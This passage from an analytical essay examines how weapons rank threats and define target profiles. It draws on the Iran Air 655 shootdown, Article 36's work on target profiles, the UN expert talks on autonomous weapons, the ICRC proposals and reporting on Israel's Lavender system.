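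Other methods carry the uncertainty through the calculation. Johansson and Falkman (2008), in *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation*, used a network of linked variables, each with a table of probabilities, because it can handle imperfect observations. Hammond works through a very small network of this kind. A target is capable of attack with probability 0.9. If it is capable, it has hostile intent with probability 0.7. If it isn't, the figure is 0.2. A target that is both capable and hostile is certainly a threat, one that is only capable is a threat with probability 0.1, and one that is only hostile with probability 0.2. Adding up the cases gives

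0.9 × 0.7 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.661

so the target is a threat with a probability of about 66%. Almost all of that comes from the first term. If an analyst thought that only 30% of capable targets had hostile intent, the answer would fall to about 34%. The result is therefore most sensitive to the number that is hardest to measure.

Hammond objects that such networks cannot distinguish even odds from ignorance, since a probability of 0.5 may mean that the evidence is balanced or that there isn't any. Hammond prefers the method developed in *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment*, by Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues, which lets an analyst leave some belief uncommitted. For example, an officer who is between 70% and 90% confident that a target with its guidance radar on will launch a weapon would put 0.7 on a launch and 0.1 on no launch, and leave the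 remaining 0.2 uncommitted. The mathematics is considerably more complicated, and the software still has to convert the beliefs back into ordinary probabilities before it can compare targets. After that conversion, a target about which nobody knows anything again looks like one with balanced evidence.

### Three objects and three answers

Suppose a defender faces three objects and has good estimates for each. The numbers here are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units.

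| | Chance it is hostile | Harm if hostile | Expected harm | Chance that engaging it succeeds | Expected harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | **0.9** | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | **8.1** |
| **B** | 0.4 | 100 | **40** | 0.1 | 4 |
| **C** | 0.02 | **1,000** | 20 | 0.2 | 4 |

A is the most likely to attack, C could cause the worst outcome, and B has the highest expected harm (the chance of hostility multiplied by the harm). Each could fairly be called "the most dangerous", and experienced people might not agree on which one is. Roux and van Vuuren report that some decision-makers judge options by the worst case and others by the average outcome, and that there is little evidence that the same person uses one method consistently across tasks.

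A defender with one shot needs to know how much harm the shot would prevent. Multiplying each object's expected harm by the chance of success gives 8.1 for A and 4 for each of the others, so the shot is best used against A, even though A has the lowest expected harm. B is more dangerous, but firing at it would help very little. Moving out of B's way might help more, but a ranking of objects doesn't include that option.

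The table also leaves out the harm done when the defender engages an object that is not hostile. Of every 100 engagements of objects like C, 98 would be against something that is not hostile. For objects like B, 60 would be, so B is probably not hostile even though it has the highest expected harm. Suppose that hitting a non-hostile object does harm 50. Engaging A then reduces total expected harm by 0.9 × (9 − 0.1 × 50) = 3.6, and engaging B reduces it by 1, but engaging C increases it by 5.8. If the harm of a mistake is 100, engaging A increases the total by 0.9, B by 2 and C by 15.6.

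A program that chooses the largest number would then fire at A, because −0.9 is larger than −2. The list also needs a "none" option with a value of zero. Because the rule of distinction is a fixed prohibition, this kind of calculation can be used to rule out a shot, but not to authorise one.

The list of options should also include waiting. Suppose a short delay would reveal for certain whether A is hostile, but would cut the chance of a successful engagement from 0.9 to 0.8. The defender would then fire only at a real attacker and avert 0.9 × 10 × 0.8 = 7.2 on average. That is less than 8.1 but much better than 3.6 or −0.9, so whether to wait depends on how bad a mistake would be, which nobody can tell from the object itself.

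### A maximum always exists

Ranking objects by danger puts one of them first even when all of them are almost certainly harmless. If three airliners are in range and the software puts their chances of being hostile at 0.001, 0.0005 and 0.0002, the first is still the most dangerous object present. If the display also rescales the scores so that the highest always reads 100, the top score no longer shows whether any object is likely to be hostile.

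The usual remedy is to set a threshold and have the system report that nothing qualifies if no object reaches it. Someone has to choose which quantity the threshold applies to, and that choice affects which objects qualify. Only A qualifies with a threshold of 0.5 on the chance of hostility, while only B and C qualify with a threshold of 15 on expected harm. The system also has to distinguish "none" from "unknown", since a contact with no data may score as low as one that has proved harmless.

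Multiplying small chances by large harms makes the ranking fragile. C ties with B if its chance of being hostile is 4% instead of 2%, and ranks above B if the chance is any higher. Telling 2% from 4% would take records of hundreds of similar encounters, which few armed forces have. Doubling the estimate of C's harm to 2,000 would also produce a tie.

Choosing the maximum also tends to select mistakes. Suppose each of fifty harmless contacts has an independent 1% chance of receiving a wildly exaggerated score. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, and that contact then ranks first. A radar that detects more objects makes such a mistake more likely, even if its accuracy on each object is unchanged.

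### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. Its report, the Department of Defense's *Formal investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compared the crew's recollections with data tapes from Aegis, the ship's radar and weapon-control system.

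When the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, Vincennes and another American warship were fighting Iranian gunboats. Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner about seven minutes later. Captain Will Rogers had known of a possible air threat for roughly three minutes and forty seconds before he decided to fire, and had spent most of that time dealing with the boats. The crew had several reasons to think the aircraft was dangerous.

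| What the crew took as a sign of attack | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|
| It sent an identification code associated with Iranian F-14s | False: it sent only its assigned civilian code |
| It was descending | False: it climbed from take-off until the missiles hit |
| It was gaining speed | True, but at the rate of a normal climb |
| It came from an airfield that the military used | True, but airliners used it as well |
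| It was heading for the ship | True, but the ship was about a mile from the centre line of the airliner's route |
| It was off that centre line | True, by just over three miles, in a corridor twenty miles wide |
| It sent out no radar signals that the ship could detect | True, and the crew knew that an F-14 could fly with its radar off |
| It did not answer warnings | True, but the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the distress frequency |

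The false identification seems to have come from how an operator used the equipment. The operator selected the airliner on the display as it left Bandar Abbas, but the device that queried aircraft for their codes stayed set to the airport's distance for almost 90 seconds. Unusual atmospheric conditions carried signals a long way, so a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the reply. The operator announced an F-14, and another crew member labelled the contact as one on the large display.

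Aegis recorded the right altitude throughout and the consoles showed it, so no equipment fault explains the reports of a descent. The large displays in front of the captain, however, could not show altitude in real time. In about the last half-minute before the decision to fire, a petty officer called out that the aircraft was descending. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have confused altitude with range, which was decreasing, or read out ranges that others took for altitudes. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who have already decided what they are facing unconsciously make new data fit.

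Later research makes that explanation more plausible. The US Navy set up a programme on decision-making under stress after this incident and an earlier one, in which the crew of USS Stark failed to recognise a real threat. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002), part of the work that followed, summarised studies of how experienced naval personnel rate aircraft. Participants first guessed the type of aircraft, and that guess determined which cues they checked and what values they expected. They checked the cues in a fairly fixed order, and the better an aircraft fitted their expectations, the less threatening they rated it. The researchers found no evidence that anyone replaced their guess when data conflicted with it. Participants tolerated the conflict, and in about 36% of cases they gave an explanation for it.

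Liebhaber and Feher also describe an algorithm built on these findings. Its ratings correlated at about 0.71 with those of 17 experienced participants, which is within the range of disagreement among the participants. This is evidence that the algorithm reproduces expert judgement, but little evidence that the judgement is right, since an algorithm that agreed perfectly with the crew of Vincennes would have recommended firing.

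The frigate USS Sides, about eighteen miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat, partly because it would not pass close to Sides, so the danger depended on which ship was being considered. The captain also considered what an F-14 could do against a ship, whereas Rogers had in mind intelligence that Iranian F-14s could carry bombs and missiles to attack surface targets. Both captains knew that the aircraft was emitting no detectable radar signals. This was taken as reassuring on Sides, but on Vincennes it was seen as consistent with a fighter approaching with its radar off.

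The senior officers who endorsed Fogarty's report disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this one report had been decisive. He argued that without the F-14 label the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. All of them, including Fogarty, held that Rogers acted reasonably on the information available.

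Crowe's argument defends the captain but makes the rating less credible. If correct values for the code and the altitude would have left the decision unchanged, the decision depended more on the crew's default assumption than on the evidence. The first operator to handle the contact had marked it "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. The scheme had a category for harmless aircraft, but the crew could not reliably put the airliner in it because no fighters were near enough to look at it. Fogarty, however, concluded that Rogers might have held fire if his only information had been the data in the ship's own system.

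The false cues also shaped the first public account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had originally announced that the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor.

### Opponents who know the cues

Crowe gave the civilian code so little weight because an attacker could send one too. American forces had seen Iranian military aircraft using every type of code and sometimes following civilian air routes.

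Imitation weakens a cue because the strength of evidence depends on how much more often it occurs under one explanation than under the other. Suppose every airliner sends a civilian code and only one attacker in twenty does. Receiving the code then multiplies the odds that the aircraft is an airliner rather than an attacker by 20. If half of all attackers learn to send it, the code only doubles those odds, so an airliner is much less able to show that it is harmless, even though its own behavior hasn't changed.

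An opponent can also exploit a system that always engages the object with the highest score. It can send a cheap decoy that looks like the worst case, let the defender use up interceptors on it, and attack with an object that scores low. A rule that gives priority to rare catastrophes, as the worst-case reading does, is particularly easy to exploit this way, because the decoy only has to raise a small suspicion of catastrophe.

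Cues are more reliable when attackers can't fake them without putting themselves at a disadvantage. Fogarty regarded altitude as one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile. He recommended telling Iran that American forces would presume aircraft over the Gulf harmless only above 25,000 feet, with separate arrangements for small aircraft and helicopters. The draft message said that no navy was "capable of assessing the intentions of an aircraft in flight". Crist rejected the recommendation because the matter was already before the international civil aviation body. The proposal would have replaced an estimate of intent with a public rule that pilots could follow. It would also have left every airliner still climbing out of a coastal airport under suspicion, as Flight 655 had been.

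### Most likely and most dangerous courses of action

Military planners use "most dangerous" in a narrower sense that avoids some of these problems. Before an operation, intelligence staff list the courses of action open to the enemy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Intelligence Preparation of the Operational Environment* (2014) makes this step part of American doctrine. Staff commonly identify both the most likely course and the most dangerous one. A commander can then build the main plan around the most likely course and keep a reserve in case the enemy takes the most dangerous one.

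Identifying both the most likely and the most dangerous course keeps probability and severity separate. Baillergeon and Sutherland (2007), in the article series *Tactics 101*, also specify that the second is the course most dangerous "to you", but they warn that staff who develop only these two discard the rest of the enemy's options. In the three-object example, a planner who did this would study A as the most likely and C as the worst, but would never look at B, which has the highest expected harm. Marine Corps University's training module *2-13 IPB Step 4* tells students to consider the full set because nobody can predict the enemy's choice with total accuracy.

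Even judging the enemy's "most likely" course of action requires guessing how the enemy thinks. In *EMLCOA 2.0*, Scribner and Terhune (2013), two Marine officers writing about how junior officers learn this analysis, say that perhaps its most common trap is mirror-imaging, in which the analyst assumes that the enemy thinks and sees the world as the analyst does. Something similar happened in the Gulf, where an aircraft flying towards people in the middle of a gun battle seemed to them to be part of it. Fogarty found that the control tower had not warned the airliner about the battle.

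Planners can also tolerate being wrong about the enemy's most dangerous course of action. If it never happens, the commander has kept some troops in reserve for nothing. But if a weapon labels an object "the most dangerous" and fires at it, the shot cannot be undone, even if the label was wrong.

### What a ranking is good for

Crews still need an order of priority, because they cannot examine several contacts at once when they have only a few minutes. If nobody writes the order down, people will follow one anyway. On the day of the shooting, Rogers gave priority to the gunboats, which the inquiry describes as the "wolf closest to the sled". His attention went to them while others interpreted the aircraft.

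Simple rules can also work well in some cases. Hammond mentions ranking threats by which is closest or which will hit first. When every object on the list is certainly an incoming missile and the missiles are all alike, either rule is quick and hard to fool, and the differences between likelihood, severity and expected harm mostly disappear. The rules become unsafe when the list includes objects that may not be threats.

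Liebhaber and Feher argue for an explicit list because it would reduce workload. Air-defence teams at the time tracked contacts of interest on paper or a status board while following radio traffic and writing reports. A computed list could draw on more data and show the most pressing contacts at a glance. The officers they consulted regarded threat as a "fuzzy concept" and distrusted numerical scores, which implied more precision than the ratings had, so the proposed display used the words high, medium and low. For each contact, it also showed which cues had raised or lowered the rating, and by how much. Such a display would have shown "descending" beside the recorded altitude, where anyone could see that it was wrong.

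A list like this is most useful for deciding where to look. C deserves early attention because the possible harm is great and the probability is low. A radio call or a second sensor may establish whether it is a threat, and checking a harmless object takes little besides time. If the same ranking were used to decide where to shoot, 98 engagements in 100 would be against the wrong thing. South African doctrine, as Roux and van Vuuren describe it, keeps the two uses separate by requiring an operator to send each engagement order by hand. They also cite research suggesting that people are poor passive monitors of automated systems, so the separation depends on the operator doing more than approving the first item on the list.

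Outsiders can also check an explicit ranking. A reviewer can feed in A, B and C, see which comes first, and ask the people responsible whether they meant that. With a log of the inputs, an investigator can rerun the ranking after an accident. Fogarty's team could replay the radar data from Vincennes second by second, but they had to bring in a psychiatrist and a physiologist to understand how the crew had weighed that data.

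## Turning a kind of target into sensor conditions

Threats have to be recognised before they can be ranked. An autonomous weapon recognises them from sensor readings, and no person looks at those readings before it fires. Richard Moyes described this process in *Target profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons.

In Moyes's model, sensors produce data, a machine analyses it, and the weapon applies force if the result meets the conditions in its target profile. A profile may consist of a weight, a pattern of heat, a sound or a radar echo, depending on what the sensors can detect.

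A gunner who fires an ordinary artillery shell chooses a place and a time, having judged that the target will be there, and doesn't have to specify what kind of thing the target is. Moyes calls this applying force to a "where and when". The user of a weapon with a target profile instead chooses a "what", meaning a kind of thing to strike, and the sensors determine the place and moment of each strike within the area and period the user has allowed. Armed forces value this because they can attack things they have not located, and can do so faster than a person could react. However, the commander doesn't know exactly where, when or against which object the weapon will apply force.

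Some guided missiles fall in between. A person picks out one radar contact and the missile follows that signal, so the person chooses the object but not the point of impact. Transcripts of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), from its last meeting on autonomous weapons under its mandate, show that states disagreed about where this middle category ends. One proposal referred to a "specific group of targets". Bangladesh's delegate said that "human control should not end with defining a category of targets" and preferred "a group of specific targets", because the first wording could let the weapon pick individual targets from a broader category.

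### The landmine

Landmines have the simplest profiles. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode at the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". A common design uses a spring that gives way under more than 10 kg. The intended target set is enemy soldiers, but the profile is everything that presses on the mine with more than 10 kg, which also includes farmers, children, cattle and cars.

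An anti-vehicle mine may need more than 150 kg of force to set it off. Far fewer things press that hard, so its profile is smaller, but it still includes tractors and buses, and can include people. Article 36 cites 2001 research at Loughborough University for the charity Landmine Action, which found that a skipping child can easily exert more than 150 kg of downward force. The designers had thought of 150 kg as the weight of a vehicle, but the fuze responds to force, and a child exerts much more force when landing hard than when standing still.

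Negotiators have argued about mine profiles for decades without using that name. They worried that sensitive fuzes, and devices that set off an anti-vehicle mine when somebody handles it, could make the mine work like an anti-personnel mine. Russia told other governments in 2003 that modern mines had fuzes that classified an object correctly with a probability above 0.95. A single figure like this does not separate errors that let a tank pass unharmed from errors that harm a bus, which is the most important distinction between them.

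### From the concept to the match

The same gap appears in stages in more advanced weapons. Article 36 gives the example of a commander who wants to use a weapon that senses engine heat to attack enemy armoured vehicles.

The human concept "enemy armoured vehicle" combines physical facts, such as armour plate, with facts about people, such as which army the crew belongs to and whether they are still fighting. The designers replace this concept with a proxy, something that usually accompanies the target and that the sensors can detect. Here the proxy is engine heat. Engine heat doesn't indicate which army the crew belongs to or whether they are still fighting, so later processing cannot recover those facts from a heat reading.

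The designers then turn the proxy into a condition by deciding how much heat, in what pattern, will count. An engine's heat varies with its age, its load and the weather, so readings on either side of the boundary may hardly differ. A doubtful reading just inside the boundary has the same effect as an unmistakable one. The condition also depends on which vehicles the designers examined. Moyes warns against testing such a sensor only on certain armoured vehicles and then telling a commander that it targets only armoured vehicles, without checking what else would trigger it.

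In the last step, the weapon compares a live sensor reading with the condition. The reading comes from one angle at one moment, perhaps through smoke. If the condition is based on heat, a tank that has stood all night with its engine off may fail to meet it, and a bus that has just climbed a hill may meet it. The comparison gives only a yes or a no, so the result doesn't show how uncertain the reading was.

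In *Article 36 Podcast episode 2*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) describe these steps as layers of translation. Moyes calls a profile a "bundle of assumptions about the outside world". The main assumption in this example is that hot engines in the area belong to enemy armour. This may be true in an empty desert but not on a motorway.

Moyes doesn't expect a commander to know the sensor values, but the commander does need to know everything that can trigger the weapon, including things nobody means to hit. A commander who doesn't know that civilian lorries match the sensor conditions can't judge whether civilian harm would be excessive. Moyes considers it wholly unsatisfactory for a commander to plead ignorance of this after a strike.

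### Narrow and wide profiles

An obvious remedy is to narrow the profile. The invented figures below show the effect. 100 armoured vehicles and 100 civilian lorries pass the sensor, and a program scores each one from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to an armoured vehicle.

| Score needed for a match | Armoured vehicles matched | Armoured vehicles missed | Lorries matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50** | 95 | 5 | 30 |
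| **70** | 80 | 20 | 8 |
| **90** | 45 | 55 | 1 |

Raising the required score from 50 to 90 spares 29 lorries and lets another 50 armoured vehicles through. The scores of the two groups overlap, so any condition strict enough to exclude a lorry also excludes every armoured vehicle with the same score or a lower one. Which row to choose depends on the consequences of each kind of error, which the table does not show. A missile that a ship's defensive gun fails to engage may kill the crew, whereas a tank that a munition circling over a road fails to engage may only be a lost opportunity. A commander could reasonably accept missing many tanks to avoid hitting one lorry.

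More information can improve both figures. A second sensor of a different kind might match 90% of the armoured vehicles and 20% of the lorries, independently of the first. If the weapon requires a match on both sensors, with the first still set at 50, it matches about 86 armoured vehicles and 6 lorries, and both figures are better than those in the middle row. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because a lorry with heavy bodywork may mislead both sensors, in which case the second adds little.

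Designers can also shorten the list of target types. Article 36 points out in its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* that a weapon that can engage fewer types of target may also match fewer unintended objects. At the extreme, a profile might consist of the sounds of a few individual enemy ships. Very little else would match it, but the weapon would be useless against any other ship, and might fail to recognise its intended targets if a refit changed the sound of their engines.

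### Profiles of things to spare

Some participants in the UN talks have suggested giving weapons a second kind of profile, for things that should stop an attack. The weapon would strike an object that matched the target profile unless it also detected, for example, an ambulance nearby.

Article 36 is wary of this. The law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless evidence shows otherwise, but a weapon that spares only what it recognises reverses that presumption, so civilians have to make themselves recognisable. The second profile also has the same faults as the first. Many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and dust can hide their markings. If fighters learn that a red cross stops certain weapons from attacking, they have a reason to paint one on a lorry, which weakens the emblem's protection for everyone else. Commanders might also use the weapon where they would otherwise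 have held back.

Moyes accepts the idea where it is simple and the surroundings are controlled, as with a ship's gun that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. To keep the safeguard from becoming an excuse for wider use, the paper proposes that users leave it out of their legal judgement. They should not launch a strike that would be acceptable only because the weapon is supposed to detect an ambulance. This gives up some of the safeguard's benefit, since a reliable one would reduce the expected harm, but it means that users have already weighed the harm that could follow if the safeguard fails and judged the strike lawful despite it.

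### Profiles learned from data

A commander needs no engineer to list the things that press on the ground with more than 10 kg, though the list is long. That is no longer true when the profile comes from machine learning, in which a program derives its own recognition rule from many labelled examples. The rule may consist of millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a turret or a gun barrel.

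Article 36 points out that the objects such a program mistakes for targets may not look like targets to a person. People can foresee that a human observer might confuse a tractor with a tank, but they can't work out a learned profile's likely mistakes by reasoning alone, and tests reveal only the mistakes that the testers' examples happen to trigger. The training data can also introduce conditions that nobody chose. If most of the pictures of enemy vehicles were taken in woodland, the program may have partly learned to recognise trees.

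The paper therefore proposes prohibiting systems whose conditions for applying force "cannot effectively be understood". The main objection is that a learned profile may be more accurate than one that people can read. A rule that allowed a crude heat threshold but banned a program that makes a third as many errors would make civilians less safe. Minor and Moyes reply that precision does not by itself reduce civilian harm, since the harm depends on how armed forces use that precision, and a precise strike with a large bomb still destroys the whole building. This is true, but it addresses precision in general, not the choice between two profiles with different error rates.

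The scope of the prohibition depends on what "understood" means. Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, ask only for functional understanding. They compare it to driving, where a driver need not know how the engine works but must know what the car will do. On that reading, a learned profile could pass if tests had established what triggers it in the kind of place where the weapon will operate. On a stricter reading, in which somebody must be able to state the features that produce a match, the prohibition would cover most modern image recognition. Moyes leaves this open and asks governments to say whether profiles built with neural networks, among other things, are acceptable.

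### Profiles that change in use

Engineers can train and test a learned profile, then freeze it so that the weapon applies the same condition on every flight. Article 36 would prohibit a system that keeps learning after activation or builds a profile from what it encounters, because when the weapon fires, it might no longer be using the profile that the commander legally assessed.

The same applies to the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to carry out before they adopt a new weapon. Moyes says a government would defeat the purpose of the review if it treated approval of a weapon's capacity to change as approval of every later change, because what a weapon treats as a target is central to understanding it. The proposal does allow people to load a different profile between missions if it has been approved and the commander understands it.

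Under the December 2025 draft text from the GGE on LAWS, states should similarly ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. By the last session, the wording allowed changes that a person had carried out or authorised. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcripts, Israel still objected, arguing that lawful updates may take place within limits that people have set beforehand. It wanted the text to bar only modifications "in a way that would violate IHL" (international humanitarian law). China feared that the paragraph might require constant human control and rule out advance authorisation.

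Israel's example is fair, since a sensor that recalibrates itself as the night gets colder is hardly choosing new targets. But Israel's wording would also permit a weapon to widen its own target profile as long as the resulting strikes were lawful, and nobody could tell whether they were lawful until the weapon had fired. A rule that distinguished adjusting to the weather from redefining the target would meet the objection better.

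Diplomats had debated a related ambiguity at the group's September 2025 session. Some states wanted to define these weapons as ones that "identify", select and engage targets. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, explains that "identify" could mean finding objects that match a profile, which all these weapons do, or developing the profile itself, which very few could do. The second meaning would have excluded almost every existing autonomous weapon from the rules. The December draft kept the word but added that a weapon still counts if a person sets the parameters of its targets.

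### Why people are harder to specify than objects

A tank remains a military object from day to day and looks much the same, but a person can become a lawful target, or stop being one, without any change that a sensor would register. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Kayser and Pletsch call people's legal status "fluid" because it depends on context and conduct.

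Each candidate proxy fails in some cases. A profile of the human body matches everyone. Requiring a rifle as well still includes police officers and, in many countries, shepherds. A uniform also matches army medics, whom the law protects. A wounded soldier may look exactly like a sniper when both are lying still. People surrender by raising their hands, waving a cloth, shouting or walking out of a building, and a program that recognised only three of these would fire on someone who used the fourth.

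Defenders of these weapons can argue that frightened soldiers misread the same signs, while a machine has no fear for its life and can wait. Waiting helps only if a later sensor reading can settle what the signs mean, and their meaning often depends on what happened earlier or on what the person says. Keeping civilians out of the area would solve part of the problem, as Article 36 accepts, but it would not protect a soldier trying to surrender there.

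Using group characteristics to define targets is particularly dangerous. Moyes recalls the suggestion that American assessments of drone strikes had counted men of military age as combatants, and asks why officials who accept that marker when counting the dead would refuse to use it when choosing targets. The laws of war do not explicitly forbid using age, race or gender to identify combatants in wars between states, although Moyes thinks none of these would be sufficient alone. A machine-learned profile may rely on such characteristics even if nobody chose to include them. The organisation's 2024 comments on the UN draft reject checking for biased data as too weak a response and call for a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

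The organisation would want this ban even if the profiles were accurate. It argues on moral grounds that a machine that kills people because they match a pattern treats them as objects, whether soldiers or civilians. A sceptic may point out that a tank's crew die just as impersonally when a weapon identifies their tank. Moyes replies that opposing profiles of people is different from opposing all harm to people. This distinction is coherent, but it would matter little to the tank crew, whose deaths the attacker fully expects. The practical case for treating people differently is stronger, because the law gives a soldier on foot many ways to stop being a target and a heat sensor can detect almost none of them.

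### The Red Cross proposals and the objections

In August 2026 the ICRC asked states to add two rules to the expert group's text. One would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing, including of soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that police forces might use such weapons, and that armed groups might acquire or misuse them.

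The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, meaning things that are military in themselves, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. The law also allows attacks on objects that have become military objectives through their use, intended purpose or location, such as a school that serves as a headquarters. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. The bus is a lawful target while it carries troops and a protected object afterwards, but it looks the same throughout. A profile written in advance can't account for such a change. Tanks seldom pose this problem because something that looks like a tank is usually a military objective.

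The ICRC says earlier drafts contained this second restriction and cites the December 2025 text. That text refers to "military objects", which is looser because it could cover the bus on its first trip.

Under either rule, a weapon's target profile could still match things its users do not intend to attack. Restricting a weapon to tanks limits what its users may aim at, but a lorry could still trigger the heat sensor. The ban on profiles of people applies to weapons designed or used to be triggered by a person, so it would probably not cover an anti-vehicle mine that a skipping child sets off by accident. Weapons that comply with either rule would still need the same testing and limits on surroundings as other weapons.

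States that oppose such rules mostly object to new obligations in general. Israel told the group that existing law is sufficient for any weapon with autonomous capabilities, and wanted the draft to present limits on target types as examples of useful practice. According to the United Nations transcript, Canada also did not regard the listed measures as cumulative obligations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia also considers existing law adequate and that the United States favours voluntary norms. On this view, the rule of distinction already protects the bus on its second trip, and restricting targets to military objectives by nature would only ban attacks that are lawful now, such as a strike on a civilian lorry that really is full of ammunition.

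The objection is correct that both proposals would forbid some lawful attacks, and the ICRC describes them as additions to existing law. It argues that a general duty to distinguish does little to help someone writing a profile weeks before the strike, so a simple rule that is slightly too broad will protect more people than a precise one that the weapon cannot apply. Article 36 adds that governments which call existing law sufficient may disagree about what it requires, such as whether a weapon may develop its own profiles.

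No binding rule contains either proposal. In November 2026 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave their experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument, without deciding whether it will be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was dropped from the mandate in the early hours of the last day, after Russia reportedly objected to it.

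### Lavender

The best-known attempt to turn membership of an armed group into data is an Israeli system called Lavender. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. Lavender is a decision-support system that produced names for officers to approve, and other people then carried out the strikes. The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would therefore not cover it.

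According to Abraham's sources, Lavender rated residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the characteristics of known members from surveillance data and searched for them in everyone else's data. These characteristics included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. In the early weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people. The army approved its widespread use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% were correct.

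If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it had no such connection. The sources said the mistakes included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. Most of these are failures of the proxy. The phone, for example, had belonged to a militant, but someone else was now using it.

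The 10% figure also applies only to the threshold used in the check, and the sources said that the threshold kept changing. Suppose a strict threshold marks 1,000 people and 900 are members, an error rate of 10%. If officers want more targets and lower the threshold, they may add another 1,000 people, of whom only 600 are members. The list then has 500 mistakes among 2,000 names, an error rate of 25%.

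The meaning of "Hamas operative" shifted, as did the cut-off. One source told Abraham that the developers had used the term loosely and had included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry in the training data. A program trained on those labels could reproduce them perfectly and still mark people whom the law protects. The sample check could not have revealed this, because it compared the names with the army's own idea of a member.

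Abraham's sources also described fixed allowances for civilian deaths. They said that in the first weeks the army permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. Such an allowance applies one proportionality judgment to a whole category of people, although the expected military advantage differs from person to person.

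The Israeli military denied using any AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one, and described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that it did not carry out strikes expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

Later reporting supports parts of Abraham's account. *IDF colonel discusses 'data science magic powder' for locating terrorists* (The Guardian, 2024) describes a recording the newspaper found of a 2023 lecture. In the lecture, an officer from Israeli military intelligence described using machine learning to find unknown members of a group from the known ones, and stressed that people made the decisions. The officer's description is hard to reconcile with the statement that the military had no such system. *Israel Loosened Its Rules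 to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (The New York Times, December 2024) reported that an order on the first day of the war had let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 but said that its forces had kept to the law.

The evidence for the error rate still comes from Abraham's anonymous sources. Human Rights Watch examined Lavender in *Questions and Answers: Israeli Military's Use of Digital Tools in Gaza* (2024) and concluded that such tools risk treating civilians as fighters. The army has published neither the sample it checked nor the definition of membership it used.

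## Who verifies the target, and when

A target profile describes a kind of object, but the law of armed conflict requires someone to check the particular object each strike will hit. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that expanded the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that each target is a military objective and that the treaty allows them to attack it. Customary law imposes the same duty on states outside the treaty, such as the United States.

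A soldier who has chosen one tank can check it and then fire. The user of an autonomous weapon activates it before anyone knows which tank it will strike, so it is unclear who checks the target and when. Sari and the ICRC give different answers to both questions.

### From a category to one object

Sari uses NATO's targeting procedure to show that selecting a target is a long process of narrowing. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, approves the sets of targets that planners may consider. Intelligence staff look for objects in those sets and build a file on each, and other staff check how accurate and recent the intelligence is. Each object is then reviewed under the law and the rules of engagement and placed on a list of valid targets, a restricted list or a no-strike list. The commander ranks the valid targets and approves some for attack. Just before firing, the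 crew has to confirm that the person or object they are about to attack is the one on the list, which NATO calls positive identification. If a target appears unexpectedly, one team may go through all these checks in quick succession.

No deployed weapon can carry out the whole sequence. A UN panel wrote that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones used in Libya in 2020 had a "fire, forget and find" capability, but Sari notes that even if accurate, this does not show that the drones did any of the earlier vetting. At the other extreme, a missile fired at a specific radar its crew has already chosen does not select a target, even if it uses a sensor to improve its aim. The difficult cases are those in between, where an operator picks a category, such as a type of enemy vehicle, and the weapon searches an area for one.

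### The four parts of verification

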